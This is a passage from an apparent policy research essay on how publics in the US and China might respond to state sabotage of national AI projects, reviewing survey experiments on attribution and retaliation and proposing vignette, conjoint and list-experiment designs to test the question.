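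### What nobody has varied

The first untested feature is the target. Leal and Musgrave found that the kind of target made less difference than the harm, which suggests that people would respond to an attack on an AI project much as they would to an attack on another facility that caused the same losses. But they compared targets that most people understand, such as hospitals and businesses. Respondents who read "AI project" might picture a laboratory working on medicines, a weapons programme or a technology company they dislike, and their answers could differ as a result.

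Existing polls can't show which picture would dominate. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* used a randomized survey experiment on more than 3,200 Americans to test what kind of local investment would win support for a new data centre. The Annenberg poll also measured attitudes to local construction. A person can oppose a data centre near her home because of its noise or electricity use and still be furious when a foreign state destroys one.

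The loss of a lead is an even less familiar kind of harm. A project set back six months loses money, which people can understand, and its position in a race, which is hard to see or measure. Leal and Musgrave found that billions of dollars of damage drew about as much support for retaliation as several deaths, so destroying expensive computers could provoke a substantial reaction without killing anyone. It is unclear whether the lost lead would make people want to retaliate more. Those who believe that the winner will dominate the world might consider it worse than a train crash, while many others would not care about it.

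In the model that Baliga and colleagues use, a lost lead might also change how much evidence people want before they support retaliation. In the earlier example, the threshold was 60% because the loss from punishing the wrong country was one and a half times the gain from punishing the right one. Retaliation can't restore the six lost months. If people therefore see only half the usual gain in it, the threshold rises to 75%. If they expect another attack and think that retaliation would prevent it, the gain might double, and the threshold would fall to about 43%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how the same attack could make people more or less cautious, depending on whether they focus on the lost months or on preventing another attack.

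One act of sabotage may achieve little, so the next attempt matters. Wildeford and Delaney note that a state could rebuild its data centres or move the training elsewhere. Backups also limit the damage. MiroHost, the company whose Kyiv data centre Russia destroyed, had reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, and only about one customer in 20 was affected. But Amazon said in September that it could not restore data stored only at two of the facilities that Iran had struck. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI industry more resilient so that a conflict over AI is less likely. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, pairs resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. If public support for retaliation depends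 on the harm done, sabotaging a project that can recover in a week should also create less pressure to retaliate.

A saboteur would have to strike such a project repeatedly, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* leaves open whether that is viable. Repeated attacks could gradually remove the protection a saboteur gets from public doubt about who is responsible. Suppose officials are 50% sure of China's guilt after the first incident, and the evidence from each further incident is one and a half times as likely if China is responsible as if it is not. The table combines these assumptions with the invented bell curve used earlier, in which the average person needs to be 60% certain before supporting sanctions.

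| Incidents so far | Officials' certainty about China | Support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 60% | 50% |
| 3 | 69% | 73% |
| 4 | 77% | 87% |

In this example, most people support sanctions by the third incident, even though no single incident comes with strong evidence. The calculation assumes that each incident provides independent evidence. If a third country were imitating Chinese hackers, its false clues would add up in the same way and point to the wrong state. Repeated incidents could also reduce support for sanctions if people became used to them. The experiments described so far asked about a single attack, so they don't show which effect is stronger.

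While the project stayed secret, the public would have no part in deciding how to respond. If the government had never disclosed the project, it could absorb the sabotage, retaliate covertly or announce both the project and the attack. Judging by the tanker experiments, publishing evidence seems to restore most of the support that a denial takes away. Here, though, the evidence might include what the project was for and how far it had progressed, so a government seeking public backing might have to give its rival useful intelligence.

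Even when people know about an attack, they may not learn how much damage it did. After the strikes on Yandex, the technology researcher Oleg Shakirov told mitk.am that nobody really knew how great the damage was, but he inferred that it was considerable because two centres were still offline. Yandex had claimed after the Sasovo strike that its key services were running, while users reported problems with email, payments and other services. If a national AI project were sabotaged, citizens would have to judge the damage from the accounts of a company that plays it down and politicians who might exaggerate it.

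The last untested feature is the rival's nuclear arsenal. Some experiments named Russia as the attacker and others named Iran, but comparing them can't show what nuclear weapons change, because the attacks and questions also differed. Fear of nuclear war might lower support for airstrikes equally after malware and after a missile. Or it might leave so little support for airstrikes after any attack that the method of attack could hardly change it. Researchers would then need to look for an effect of method on support for sanctions and cyberattacks.

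### What is known about the Chinese public

Wildeford and Delaney assume for simplicity that China would sabotage an American project, and the American samples suit that case. But the US could also sabotage a Chinese project. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that the US government hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans on a wide variety of tasks. The experiments don't show whether Chinese citizens would demand retaliation for such an intervention, because none of them included Chinese respondents. Shandler and colleagues compared Americans, Britons and Israelis, and Jensen and Valeriano also surveyed Russians. The players on China's side in Jensen and Banks's wargame showed only how they imagined Chinese leaders would behave.

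Doubt about who was responsible for an attack probably lowers support for retaliation in China too, but the level of support could be quite different, as it was between Israelis and Americans in the railway experiment. If Chinese respondents, like American ones, give rivals less benefit of the doubt than allies, they would give the United States little, and a denial from Washington might achieve less than one from a friendly country.

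Chinese respondents might also care less than Americans about losing a lead in AGI. CNAS concludes that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not the guiding goal for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley. The Chinese public might still resent an American attack on Chinese soil as a national humiliation. Chinese officials would have more control over whether the public heard about the attack, so public opinion would constrain them less and a survey would be less useful for predicting their response.

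### An experiment that would test the question

A direct test would need two parts, because no single design can both isolate the effect of an AI target and weigh all the other features. The first part is a vignette experiment with four versions, in which malware or a missile destroys either a data centre used for a national AI project or a power plant. All four versions give the same number of deaths, cost, and evidence against China on the same day. Researchers could then compare the cyber discounts for the two targets. If the true discounts differed by 9 percentage points, researchers would need about 3,900 respondents in each country to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

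The second part is a conjoint experiment in which every attack hits the AI project and the other features vary at random.

| Feature | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Method | Malware, arson, missile |
| Deaths | None, six, two hundred |
| Effect on the project | One week's delay, six months' delay and the loss of its lead |
| Certainty about the attacker | 50%, 75%, 95% |
| Discovery | Same day, five months later |
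| Suspect's reaction | Admits it, says nothing, denies it |
| Earlier sabotage | None, two previous incidents |

These features make 648 combinations, some of them implausible. A missile strike wouldn't go unnoticed for five months, and a suspect's admission would usually raise certainty above 50%. The researchers should exclude such combinations, but then they can't compare the average malware attack with the average missile strike, because only the malware attacks would include late discoveries. They should instead compare malware attacks and missile strikes discovered on the same day, with the same certainty and the same reaction from the suspect.

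If 3,000 people each judged six attacks, the researchers would have 18,000 judgements, or about 2,000 for each combination of method and death toll before any exclusions. That is roughly enough to detect a cyber discount that shrinks by 6 points when people die, which would test the claim by Shandler and colleagues far more precisely than their railway clips did. Telling half the respondents that the project had been secret until the attack would also test the effect of secrecy without lengthening the questionnaire much.

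For each attack, respondents should rate their support for every response separately, from a public accusation to sanctions, sabotage of the rival's own AI project, an airstrike on its data centres and a nuclear strike. They should then choose the one they prefer. Including sabotage of the rival's AI project would show whether people want retaliation to match the attack's target as well as its method, as Ukraine seems to have done. Respondents should also say how sure they are of the attacker's identity, whether they think the attacker meant to kill, and whether they consider the attacked project legitimate. Without these answers, lower support for retaliation after malware would again have several possible explanations.

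Experiments that vary whether the sabotage kills anyone need particular care, because respondents may assume that hackers who killed six technicians were more ruthless than hackers who killed nobody. Researchers could address this by letting chance decide the outcome within the story, as Dafoe and colleagues recommend. In both versions, the same malware would shut down the same cooling system, but an alarm would get the technicians out in time in one version and fail in the other.

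The same questionnaire should go to people in the United States and China, with the roles reversed in the Chinese version, and to people in a third country allied with one of them, who may be harder to convince about who the attacker was. Chinese respondents may hesitate to contradict their government, and a list experiment could help with this. Half the respondents see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "China should not retaliate". Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, so no individual reveals her view. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement. The estimates are imprecise, so the researchers would have to limit the method to one or two questions and recruit more people for them.

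A smaller sample of officials and officers should answer the same questions, since they would propose the response. Some of them could also play the scenario as a wargame in which the other side replies.

Suppose that, in the experiment, support for airstrikes is 12 points lower after a malware attack than after a missile attack when the attacker's identity is uncertain, but only 2 points lower when everyone knows who did it. A saboteur using malware could then expect leniency only while its identity stayed uncertain, and better forensic work at AI companies would do more to deter it than threats aimed specifically at cyberattacks. If the gap stayed near 12 points in both cases, malware would be safer than a missile even for a saboteur who expected the victim to identify it within hours.
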